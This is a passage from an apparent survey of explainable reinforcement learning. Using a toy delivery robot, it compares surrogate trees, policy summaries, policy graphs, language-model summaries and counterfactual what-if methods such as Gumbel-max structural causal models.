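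"Why" questions can look like a counterexample to the division because they can be answered without looking inside the policy. The usual approach is to train a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy, and to explain the surrogate's choice. Mishra and colleagues use a decision tree that matches the policy in at least 99 per cent of cases. It is doubtful whether they can infer from this figure, as they do, that the explanations are highly accurate. The robot's two trees both match its policy in every state, yet they give different reasons for taking Short at dry/4. The tree that tests the floor first gives "floor dry", and the other gives "charge below 6".

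Perfect agreement on actions therefore does not establish an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how closely it matches what actually determines the policy's behaviour. The explanation of why the robot acted still depends on a decision model, but that model is now the surrogate. This may not matter to someone who wants to predict the robot's actions, but it probably should matter to an engineer looking for a fault in the original network.

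What-if questions are model-independent only in that they don't require a particular decision model. The toolkit handles them with a single run of the model, though Lim and colleagues mention that users can also create the new situation in reality and then read the why explanation.

But someone who asks "what if the robot had taken Short?" at wet/10 wants to know about consequences. The policy never takes Short in that state, so the explainer needs an environment model, which includes the 0.2 chance of a slip. In a longer task, the explainer would also need *rollouts*, simulated runs of the policy from a given state, and would have to query the policy at every step. The answer would still be the same for any decision model that behaved identically, so it counts as model-independent in Lim and Dey's sense, even though it requires an environment model.

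Explanations of a policy's certainty are harder to classify as model-independent or model-dependent. Some policy networks output a probability for each action, and anyone who can see these probabilities can read the certainty of a choice directly from them. Otherwise, the explainer has to inspect the network's internals or, if the policy chooses at random, query it repeatedly in the same state.

The chance of success is a separate matter, and a record of past runs can be enough to estimate it. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, compared three ways of estimating this chance for simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to cross a set of rooms without leaving through the wrong door. The three methods were:

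- **Records.** The program counts how often the robot took an action in a state and how many of those occasions belonged to successful runs. It then divides the second number by the first.
- **A second table.** While learning the action values, the robot learns a parallel table in which a 1 for completing the task replaces the reward.
- **Action values.** A formula converts an action value into a probability, using the logarithm of its ratio to the reward for completing the task.

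Cruz and colleagues found that the second and third methods came close to the first while using much less memory. The third would fail on the delivery robot because its formula assumes that an action value reflects the distance to a single final reward, but the robot also receives penalties for every step and for slipping. Short has a value of 0 on a wet floor, so the formula gives it a zero chance of success, although four runs out of five succeed.

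Lim and colleagues' 2019 paper instead groups certainty with inputs and outputs under "system state", and groups "what if" with "why", "why not" and "how to" under "inference mechanism". This sorts questions by subject, and a what-if question does probe how the system makes its inferences. The earlier division is more useful to someone building an explanation tool, provided that how-to questions and the two kinds of certainty are treated separately.

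### What each question requires

Explainers for a learned policy differ in the access they need. A customer may only be able to query the policy, while its developer can also inspect the network, run a simulator and read the *reward function*, the rule that assigns rewards. Access to the reward function matters for explaining an action's purpose, because the action values alone do not show that the robot takes Long to avoid a slip.

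The table lists these requirements for each type of question. It is an original analysis based on the definitions and cases above. It splits some types because their different interpretations require different access, and it assumes the lists of features and actions are known.

| Question | Queries to the policy | Policy's internals or action values | Environment model | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
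| Inputs and outputs | None | No | No | No |
| What | One, or a log of the action | No | No | No |
| What if, about the action | One, on the altered state | No | No | No |
| What if, about the consequences | One per simulated step | No | Yes | Only to put a value on the result |
| Why or why not, citing conditions on the state | Many, if a surrogate is used | Yes, to describe the policy's own mechanism | No | No |
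| Why or why not, citing rewards | Only for rollouts | Action values, unless rollouts replace them | Only for rollouts | Yes, to show where the values come from |
| How to get another action | Usually many | No, but they can shorten the search | Only to check that the change is achievable | No |
| How to get another outcome | Many | No | Yes | No |
| Certainty about the action | Repeated, if the policy is random | Action probabilities, if the output omits them | No | No |
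| Certainty about success | One per simulated step, or none with a record of outcomes | No | Yes, unless there is a record of outcomes | No |

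## What explanations

A policy's inputs are what it receives before acting, its outputs are the actions it can take, and the answer to a "what" question is its current action. All three are easy to state for the robot because its two features and two actions already have names. Many learned policies have unnamed inputs and actions, so someone has to name them, and badly chosen names can make a true answer misleading.

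### Inputs and actions without names

An agent that plays a video game may receive only a grid of pixel values. A list of those values would answer the inputs question accurately, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the agent. Saulières describes methods that extract the game's *sprites*, the images of its characters and objects, and then train a decision tree to imitate the policy from the sprites and their positions. People can read such a tree, but the policy never receives the list of sprites. Similarly, if the robot had a camera instead of a floor sensor, "the floor is wet" would be someone's interpretation of the image. If the network actually responded to glare, the robot might also take Long on a dry, polished floor, and an explanation that listed "the floor is wet" as an input would not reveal this.

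Motor commands raise the same difficulty for actions. A car's controls take a continuous range of values, and a steering angle poorly describes what the car is doing. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) used 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They set thresholds on speed, acceleration and steering to label each moment with a manoeuvre, such as braking or turning left. They also described the car's situation with eleven readable features, such as whether a pedestrian was ahead. Whether a slight loss of speed counts as braking depends on the threshold. Their data gave the positions of traffic lights but not their colours, so they assumed every light was red when they assessed how the car approached it.

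Even naming the action can be uninformative. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup, the action "interact" can pick up an onion, fill a pot or serve a dish, depending on what is in front of the agent. The answer "it interacted" is correct in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Memory makes the inputs harder to state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes agents that decide from an internal state, which can be as simple as a window of recent observations and actions. Suppose the robot senses the floor at the door but chooses its route later, at a fork where it can sense only its charge. With charge for 10 steps, it would take Long on some runs and Short on others, even though it observed the same thing at the fork each time. An explanation that lists the inputs would have to include the remembered floor. A recurrent neural network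 holds its memory in a set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next, and nobody can simply look up the floor in them. Saulières cites two projects that convert such networks into finite-state machines, where each of a limited number of memory states has one action attached. That makes the memory easier to inspect, though someone still has to work out what each state stands for.

### Clips of important moments

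For the robot, a table with four rows answers "what does it do?" for the whole policy. Most policies have far too many states for a table, and watching them run takes a long time, much of it uneventful. A *policy summary* shows a small selection of moments instead. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments by an importance score, which is the gap between the largest and the smallest action value in a state:

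I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in s. The score is high where a wrong choice would be much worse than the best one. For the robot at dry/4, it is 8 − (−4) = 12. In the other three states it is 4: 4 − 0 at wet/10, 8 − 4 at dry/10 and 0 − (−4) at wet/4.

The algorithm runs the policy in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips as a summary. Each clip shows an important state along with the states before and after it, because a single moment is hard to interpret. When the policy reaches a state that scores higher than the lowest-scoring important state in the summary, the algorithm replaces that state's clip with a clip of the new one. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each.

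If the robot's summary had room for one clip, it would show the robot taking Short at dry/4. This is a poor choice. Most people would have guessed that action, because the short route is safe there and the long one is impossible, and the clip leaves out wet/10, the only state where the robot takes Long. The score for dry/4 is high only because Long would be disastrous there. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. They also note that the score relies on the agent's own action values, so if the agent is badly trained, the score may miss the states that people would find important.

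A second clip would not help, because the basic algorithm would show runs from dry/4 in both. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids such repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose the two clips show dry/10 and wet/10. A run from dry/4 would replace the dry/10 clip, because those two states differ in one feature, and the wet/10 clip would stay, so the viewer would see both routes.

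Amir and Amir tested the summaries with agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 rounds of a Pac-Man game. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made it easier to tell the two weaker agents apart. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy, perhaps because a viewer cannot tell what a short summary has left out.

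These experiments are from 2018, and later work found limits to the method. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, which makes their summaries look alike. For example, a robot that took Short in every state would produce the same clip from dry/4, but would slip on a fifth of its runs from wet/10. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses more than the gap in action values to select moments, and can also show sequences of relevant states.

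### Policy graphs

Clips do not show how one situation leads to another. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that a trained agent can choose an action in any state but cannot provide a plan. A *policy graph* supplies part of this missing information. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow gives an action and how often it led from one node to another. Building the graph requires only records of states and actions, so the method works without access to the policy's internals.

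The grouping can make the robot's choices look random when they are not. Suppose someone groups the robot's states by floor alone, and all four states are equally common. On a wet floor, the graph would show the robot taking Long half the time and Short half the time. Adding the charge to the description would remove the apparent randomness.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, found a similar effect in Overcooked. They replaced the original agents with policies derived from their graphs. In one kitchen, where the agents had to pass ingredients over a counter, the policy from the simplest graph scored an average of zero, compared with 108 for the original pair. Adding what the partner was holding to the state description made no difference, but adding the direction in which the partner stood brought the score back to the original level.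 But a more detailed description splits the same observations among more nodes, which makes each estimated probability less reliable.

To get from counts to purposes, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ask a person to propose *desires*. A desire is a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states, such as "interact" while holding soup at the serving counter. A node's *intention value* is the probability, calculated from the graph, that the agent will fulfil the desire from there. The algorithm works backwards from the states where the desire can be fulfilled. People then choose a *commitment threshold*, such as 0.5, and disregard any intention value below it. Desires here are hypotheses and intentions are probabilities, and using them requires no claim about the agent's mind.

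The graph then provides three kinds of answer:

- What the agent intends: every desire whose intention value reaches the threshold.
- How it will fulfil a desire: the path found by moving, at each step, to the next node with the highest intention value.
- Why it takes an action: the expected increase in an intention value as a result of that action.

In one example, an agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The answer to "what" is that the agent intends to serve soup, with a value of 0.82. The answer to "how" is that it will take the soup, move right, move down and hand the soup over. The answer to "why" it takes the soup is a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01.

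The method tends to produce small increases, such as this 0.01, even for obviously useful actions. A node's intention value already averages over what the policy usually does there. If the policy always takes the same action in a node, that action cannot improve on the average, and its expected increase is zero unless it fulfils the desire directly. At wet/10, the probability that the robot will deliver the parcel is 1 both before and after it sets out on Long. The graph would therefore show no increase to explain the choice of Long, even though Long prevents a slip. The what and how answers do not have this problem.

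These explanations depend on someone guessing the agent's desires correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, one Overcooked agent had an identifiable intention 77 per cent of the time, and the estimated chance that it would fulfil that intention was 91 per cent. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving soup had an identifiable intention only about 15 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold would produce more answers, but more of them would be wrong.

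When several agents act independently, even the order of events can be unclear. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) merge the agents' separate logs into one diagram, linking the logs through tasks that agents complete together. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown. If a user asks what the agents do after task C, the program might answer that they complete D and E and may also complete B. Here "may" means only that the order is uncertain. The program omits "may" for D if D directly followed C in at least one simulated run, even if D did not follow C in the others.

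### Summaries written by a language model

A graph can be too large to read, and viewers of clips have to find the patterns themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe the patterns in words. A program called a *captioner* first turns each observation and action into text, such as a description of nearby objects followed by "move forward". The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the captions from 50 runs and a description of the task, then summarises the agent's behaviour. Its output varies, so it writes ten summaries. SySLLM converts these into vectors that represent their meaning, ranks them by distance from the average vector, and keeps one from the middle of the ranking. This avoids summaries near the average, which tend to be general, and those far from it, which tend to dwell on details.

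The final version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), covers nine agents in small grid worlds and in Crafter, a survival game. Crafter runs can be too long for the language model to process at once, so it summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the generated summaries covered 84 per cent of the students' points, and the students accepted 84 per cent of the generated points. All the students who assessed one agent rejected a claim that it frequently checked for walls. A newer model than GPT-4 Turbo might make fewer such errors, but it would still have only the information in the captions.

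The user study compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, using three agents that had to unlock a door. One was efficient, another could see only nearby squares, and the third acted at random. After exclusions, there were 192 participants. In one task, they watched two minutes of either the efficient or the short-sighted agent and then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on every measure, and 75.5 per cent of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. In the other task, each participant saw only text or only clips and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents, though the text made people more confident about the short-sighted agent. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that people prefer the text than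 that it improves their understanding.

### Whether a description explains

Some participants said that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. One had noticed it turning at apparently random corners and wrote that the summary gave the reason. The summary of the short-sighted agent described it as using a right-wall method, moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. But the language model was given only captions of the agent's behaviour and had no access to the network. These participants therefore took a description of a pattern in the agent's behaviour as the reason for it.

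There is a good case that such answers only describe behaviour rather than explain it. Amir and Amir distinguish their aim, showing which actions an agent will take, from explaining an action it took. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) calls its approach a "non-causal description" of behaviour. "The robot took Long" states the fact to be explained without explaining it. A pattern goes further by showing that a choice was typical, but it does not show what in the network produces the pattern.

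However, people who ask why something happened sometimes do not know what happened. Someone waiting for the parcel may ask why it is late, and "The robot took the longer route" is a good answer because the choice of route explains the delay. Another person may see the robot arrive after 6 steps, wrongly assume that it got stuck on the short route, and ask why. Any reason given for its getting stuck would be false, so this person needs to be told that the robot took Long.

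A what answer can therefore explain an outcome or correct a false assumption, even though it does not explain the choice it reports. As a result, the wording of a question does not reliably show which kind of answer the person needs. The person waiting for the parcel may only need to hear that the robot took Long, but that answer is no help to an engineer who already knows the route and asks why the robot took it.

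## What-if explanations

Someone who asks "What if the floor had been dry?" about a robot may want to know one of three things: which action the policy would choose in another state, what would follow if the robot took another action, or how a particular past run would have ended if one thing about it had been different. The last of these is the hardest to answer because it needs an assumption about chance that no one can check from records of outcomes.

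### Another state

To find out what the robot at wet/10 would do at dry/10, we can query its policy once on dry/10, and it returns Short. This answer is exact and comes from the policy itself rather than a surrogate. If the policy chooses actions at random, we can query it repeatedly, and the answer is how often it chooses each action.

The change is harder to specify when the policy has memory. Suppose again that the robot senses the floor at the door and picks its route later, at a fork. If the explainer changed only what the robot senses at the fork, the robot would still remember the wet floor and take Long. The explainer has to change the reading at the door and run the policy forward from there.

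The same experiment works on language models, with the prompt in place of the state. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a program that samples 30 responses to a prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 separate experiments and measures how much each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour. One explanation it produced was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

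Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a network's internal activity help to predict the results of such edits. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the output of one of three tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. This doesn't show that the tools are useless, because most of the behaviours were simple and people mainly use these tools where they can't run the experiment. But anyone who can run a policy on the altered input has little reason to predict the result from the policy's internal activity.

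### Another action

To show what would happen if the robot took Short at wet/10, a simulator has to override the policy's choice there and then let the policy choose every later action. Over many rollouts, the robot slips 20 per cent of the time and the average return converges to 0, the action value of Short.

A few rollouts can give a badly wrong answer. Ten of them have an 11 per cent chance of containing no slip at all, in which case Short would appear to be worth 8. Even with 100, the average has a standard error of 1.6, which is large beside the true gap of 4 between the two routes. (Setting the results for Short beside those for Long is the start of a why-not explanation.)

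In longer tasks, a what-if question is also ambiguous about what happens after the first changed action. "What if the car had driven more slowly?" could mean that it brakes once and then drives as usual, or that it drives slowly all the way. An action value covers only the first case, because by definition the policy chooses every later action. Driving slowly all the way is a different policy, so the simulator has to run that policy.

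### A past run

Suppose the robot started at wet/4, took Short and slipped. A lighter load would have cut the risk of a slip from 20 to 10 per cent. Would the robot have slipped anyway?

Simulating new runs with the lighter load gives 10 per cent, but that is an intervention and does not account for the slip that occurred. In Pearl's procedure for counterfactual reasoning, the explainer infers the chance factors from what happened, changes one thing, and replays the run with those same factors.

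Whether the robot would still have slipped with the lighter load depends on how the model represents chance. Suppose each run has one random number between 0 and 1, and the robot slips if that number is below 0.2 with the normal load or below 0.1 with the lighter load. Because the robot slipped with the normal load, the number must have been below 0.2. Half of the numbers in that range are also below 0.1, so the probability that it would still have slipped is 50 per cent. If each load has its own independent random number, the slip gives no information about the number for the lighter load, and the probability is 10 per cent.

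Test runs can't establish which of these is right, however many we do, and the table shows why. It sorts 100 typical runs on a wet floor by how each would end under both loads. The last column adds a stranger possibility, in which the lighter robot slips when the number is above 0.9, perhaps because it skids on patches that a heavier one grips.

| How the run would end | Same draw, same direction | Independent draws | Same draw, opposite direction |
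|---|---|---|---|
| A slip with either load | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| A slip only with the normal load | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| A slip only with the lighter load | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| No slip with either load | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Chance that a robot that slipped with the normal load would also have slipped with the lighter one | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Every column gives 20 slips with the normal load and 10 with the lighter one. Tests can measure only these totals, because each run has only one load. More runs would make the totals more precise but would not show which of the three columns is correct.

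Evidence about what caused a slip can help show how much the actual and what-if cases share the same chance events. Counts of slips cannot show this, so a photograph of the floor could be more useful than another thousand runs. If the robot slipped on a puddle that would have been there whatever it carried, the two cases probably share most of their chance events. If the slip came from tiny variations in the wheels' movement that a different load would have changed, it is more accurate to draw the chance events independently for each case.

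### Structural causal models and Gumbel-max

A *structural causal model* makes the assumption about chance explicit. It gives each variable a function that calculates its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and it gives the noise terms a probability distribution. For the robot, the function for slipping takes the floor, the load and the noise as inputs. Together, these determine the outcome, so fixing the noise makes a replay possible. An environment model gives only the probability of each outcome, and many structural causal models give the same probabilities, including the one in each column of the table.

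The choice gets harder with more than two outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with a numerical example. Four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurred. A single random number between 0 and 1 can decide the outcome if each outcome has an interval as long as its probability. Replaying the same random number under the different action gives outcome 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The answer therefore depends on an arbitrary ordering. Outcome 3 is also a peculiar answer, because the different action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

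Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. The replay may switch from the observed outcome to another only if the change multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the example, this condition permits outcome 4, whose probability rises by a factor of 2.5, and excludes outcome 3.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome *j* its own noise term and selects the outcome with the highest total:

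outcome = the *j* that maximises log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the outcome's probability and each uⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The transformed noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each outcome is selected with probability pⱼ. To replay a case, the explainer samples noise that would have produced the observed outcome, swaps in the new probabilities and computes which outcome is selected.

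For the robot to slip, the noise for "slip" has to exceed the noise for "no slip" by more than log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, with the normal load, and by more than log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, with the lighter load. Half of the noise samples that pass the first threshold also pass the second, so the model gives a 50 per cent chance that a robot that slipped with the normal load would also have slipped with the lighter one. This is the same answer as with the single random number. When there are only two outcomes, any model that satisfies counterfactual stability must give this answer.

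The condition is reasonable but still an assumption, and Gumbel-max can also give odd results. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a case with three possible next states, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. B occurred. In the altered case the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, but Gumbel-max raises the chance of C from 0.6 to 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this hard to accept because C could have happened the first time and did not.

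Lally and colleagues prefer to calculate the highest and lowest answers that any compatible causal model could give. For the slipping robot, their formulas give a range of 0 to 50 per cent with no further assumptions. The range narrows to between 10 and 50 per cent when they add counterfactual stability and a requirement that seeing an outcome must not make it less likely in the replay, or make a possible but unseen outcome more likely. Independent draws are still allowed because Lally and colleagues impose stability only for the outcome that occurred, whereas Oberst and Sontag impose it for every outcome that could have occurred.

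A range is the more honest answer, but it may be too wide to be useful. The ranges for single steps had an average width of 0.14 in a simulation of sepsis treatment and 0.55 in a highly random grid world. Wide ranges also compound over the steps of a run. Still, a range of 10 to 50 per cent for the robot's chance of falling shows that it would have had at least an even chance of staying upright with the lighter load.

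### Changes the policy cannot see

Some what-if questions concern facts that are not among the policy's inputs. Suppose new wheels cut the risk of a slip on a wet floor to 5 per cent. Short at wet/10 would then be worth −2 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 6, against 4 for Long. The robot would still take Long, because the floor and charge it senses are unchanged and its policy has no input for the risk. A robot retrained with the new wheels would take Short.

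The question "What would the robot do if wet floors were safer?" therefore has two correct answers, depending on whether the policy is retrained. Fitting the wheels makes no difference to deliveries from wet/10 until someone retrains the robot. At wet/4 the benefit is immediate, because the robot already takes Short there and now slips less often.

People can easily get this wrong after hearing a good explanation of the robot's purpose. "It took Long to avoid a slip" suggests that the robot might choose differently if the risk changed, but the policy only reflects the risk during training. The load in the slipping example isn't an input to the policy either. Making it lighter would raise the value of Short on a wet floor to 4, the same as Long at wet/10, so even a retrained robot could reasonably take either route.

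### Altered states that could never occur

A policy returns an action for any input in the right format, including inputs that never occur. The robot's battery always starts with enough charge for either 10 steps or 4. For a charge of 7, the one-sentence rule gives Long. A neural network that had learned the same four choices might switch routes at 5 or at 9, because its training didn't determine where to switch. Its answer for 7 would be true of the network but irrelevant to any delivery the robot will make.

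Other altered states are contradictory. If the network receives the floor's condition as two numbers, one for wet and one for dry, changing only the first from 1 to 0 produces a state in which the floor is neither. Careless edits to camera images can also produce contradictory states, and there is no warning in the policy's output.

One remedy is to generate altered states with a model trained on real ones. A survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describes a 2020 method that learns to generate states and searches for ones with a chosen property, such as states where the agent predicts low reward, so that people can see how the agent behaves there. Searching for a state that produces a chosen action belongs to how-to explanations. Training on real states should make obviously unrealistic states rarer, but a state that looks realistic can still be one that no run could reach.

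Some impossible states are worth including in what-if explanations. A broken sensor, for example, might well report that a floor is neither wet nor dry, and an engineer would want to know what the robot would do in that case.

### Errors in simulators

Answers to questions about other actions and past runs are only as good as the environment model used to produce them. A model learned from the agent's own experience tends to be least accurate for states the agent seldom visits, and these questions are often about such states. Suppose the robot's model keeps separate counts for each state, and during training the robot tried Short at wet/10 only ten times, slipping once. The model would estimate the risk of slipping at 10 per cent and the value of Short at 4, so the robot's preference for Long would look arbitrary.

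Small errors accumulate over a long rollout. If a simulator has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error at each step, only about 60 per cent of 50-step rollouts will have no serious errors. After an error, the policy responds to a situation that the real environment would not have produced, so its later actions may be wrong too.

*Woulda Coulda Shoulda* (2019) addresses the difficulty of simulating realistic experience from scratch. Its method takes recorded episodes and models how each would have gone with different actions, which ties the simulation to circumstances that occurred. This reduces the difficulty but does not remove it, as Oberst and Sontag's experiment shows.

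Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis, who had four vital signs and could receive three treatments. A near-optimal policy treated 1,000 of them. The researchers then hid one vital sign, the glucose level, and whether the patient had diabetes. They learned an environment model from the remaining data and trained a new policy on that model. The new policy was much worse than the old one, but it scored higher under two standard evaluation methods and when they replayed the recorded patients with Gumbel-max.

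The replays did make it possible to find the fault. For about 10 per cent of the patients, the record ended in death and the replay usually ended in discharge. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended in discharge. The learned model had no information about glucose, and low glucose was rare, so it predicted that a patient with three normal signs would probably go home once treatment stopped. A doctor with the patient's chart could have seen the problem at once, but an average over all 1,000 patients would have hidden it.

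### A language model that questions a simulator

Someone has to decide which what-if questions are worth asking, and in a busy scene there are a great many. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give this job to a language model. Their program, AXIS, which they first released in 2025, takes a question such as why a car changed lanes and lets the model run experiments in a driving simulator before it answers. The model has four commands:

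- *add* puts another vehicle on the road.
- *remove* takes one away.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time.
- *what* looks up a vehicle's state or action at a given time.

After each experiment, the program turns the simulated movements and rewards into text, and the language model drafts an explanation. This can continue for up to ten rounds, or the model can stop once it has enough information. In one example, removing vehicle 1 left the other cars in their lanes, so the explanation attributed vehicle 0's lane change to vehicle 1. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane made its drive less safe and less efficient. To keep the experiments realistic, the 2025 version by Gyevnár and colleagues attaches a condition to each manoeuvre, such as an empty neighbouring lane for a lane change.

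Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenes of up to five vehicles. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by experts. No human participants took part. Each of the five models scored higher with AXIS than without a simulator, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because the AXIS figures use the best round of each session, chosen by its correctness and preference scores, while the models without a simulator had a single attempt.

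The judge also predicted the car's goal and next action from each explanation. Its accuracy on goals rose by 14 to 23 percentage points for four of the five models, while its accuracy on the next action rose for two and fell for three. With no explanation, the judge got 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions right, and it did worse than this with some of the AXIS explanations. Most of these figures have a standard error of about 10 points, so only the larger differences are informative.

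The explanations were most reliable when every vehicle drove rationally. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly overlooked it, and they never tried an experiment that forced a vehicle to act irrationally. They also struggled with vehicles hidden from view. A simulator only shows the results of the queries it is given, and these models did not choose the right ones. Newer models may do better, but their explanations will still depend on good queries.

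### When the policy itself is random

In the slipping example, the randomness came from the floor. A language model acting as an agent usually samples its actions at random, so the same problem arises when we ask what it would have done in another situation, given what it did in this one.

Applying Gumbel-max to the words the model produces can give absurd answers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the altered scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. The replay makes "2" more likely because the agent chose "2" before, so a cautious agent acts recklessly in the replay. If the new scene has an extra option, the replay has no inferred noise for it.

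The remedy is to infer the noise, or chance factors, from the meaning of the action. A person or another language model first defines a category, such as cautious or courageous. The method then infers the noise behind the observed category, calculates which category that noise would produce in the new scene, and picks an action that fits, giving more weight to actions the agent was already more likely to choose. With the lion, this favours the cautious options. The method requires only samples of the agent's output, not access to its internals.

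In one test, Pona and colleagues altered a small language model, GPT-2 XL, to write about women instead of men, then worked out how its existing biographies of men would have read after the change. The most likely profession changed in 40 per cent of cases when they replayed the individual words and in 4 per cent with their method. The pronouns changed about as much with either approach. The comparison is somewhat circular because the method is designed to preserve the profession, which is also what the score measures. Still, it shows that the method can preserve a chosen feature without undoing the alteration.

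Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions whether these methods are necessary. Beckers treats a language model's sampling as truly random, so the original output contains no information about what a different prompt would have produced, and the explainer should just run the model again on the new prompt. Applied to the slipping robot, this view gives the independent-draws answer of 10 per cent. Beckers adds that Gumbel methods favour outputs close to the original. Explanations usually aim to find a small change in the prompt that makes a large difference to the output, and this bias makes such changes harder to find.

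Beckers's default seems better for a policy's own random choices. A puddle would still have been there if the load had been lighter, but nothing comparable in a language model's sampling normally carries over from one prompt to the next. Abstract counterfactuals make more sense when the asker wants to treat caution as a lasting trait, for example because the language model is playing a particular person in a simulation. If that person hid from a bear, we would expect them to be wary of a lion too.

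## Why explanations based on the state

The simplest explanation for why the robot took Long is the state it was in. The floor was wet and the battery had enough charge. Anyone can read this explanation from the robot's one-sentence rule, but not from a neural network. For networks, researchers mainly either fit a readable surrogate model and report its conditions, or score each feature by its influence on the network's output.

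### Surrogate trees

To build a surrogate tree, we run the policy, record each state and the action the policy chose, and fit a decision tree to these pairs with the actions as labels. To explain an action, we pass its state through the tree and list the tests along the path. Lim and Dey's toolkit does the same when the tree is the decision model itself. Saulières lists 34 works that imitate a policy with a surrogate, and half of them use decision trees.

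PolicyExplainer, by Mishra and colleagues, works this way. In one of its tasks, a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. A participant in the user study noticed that the explanation for moving south included the positions of the taxi and the passenger, but not the destination. This omission is informative if the tree matches the policy exactly, because a feature missing from the path then cannot change the action while the path's conditions hold. A feature's presence is weaker evidence that it matters, since paths often contain redundant tests.

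Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted the trees to reach their agreement of at least 99 per cent, reasoning that they had the whole set of states and needed no separate test. That is reasonable for the taxi task, which has a limited number of states. But the task of choosing drugs for simulated HIV patients has continuous measurements, and they kept only the 568 states that scored highest for importance. Agreement on those states is weak evidence of agreement for patients whose measurements fall between them.

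High average agreement can also hide errors in rare states. Suppose only one delivery in 100 starts at wet/10, the only state in which the policy takes Long. A tree that always outputs Short would agree with the policy 99 per cent of the time, but it would be wrong every time the robot took Long, which is probably when people would ask for an explanation. We could catch the error by checking whether the tree and the policy agree in that state, but we would still have no explanation to give.

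One remedy is to train the tree on more of the states where mistakes do the most harm. Milani and colleagues describe VIPER, a 2018 method that does this by favouring states with a large gap between the policy's expected return and the lowest action value. VIPER would not help the robot. The robot's gaps are the same as its HIGHLIGHTS scores, which are highest at dry/4, so the share of wet/10 in the training data would fall from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Giving both actions equal weight would work better. Milani and colleagues also warn that a surrogate is trained only on the states in its example runs, so it may fail in new situations.

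In the user study, ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer's diagrams with text from a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah. They read explanations of the taxi's actions and said when they thought they had understood. All ten preferred the diagrams, and some gave up on the text, which listed every condition for an action in long sentences. Mishra and colleagues did not test whether the students could predict the taxi's next move, so the study shows that the explanations seemed clear, not that they improved understanding. All ten also agreed that the diagrams increased their trust in the agent, but that trust may be misplaced when the explanations come from a surrogate that does not match the agent's policy.

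### Saliency maps

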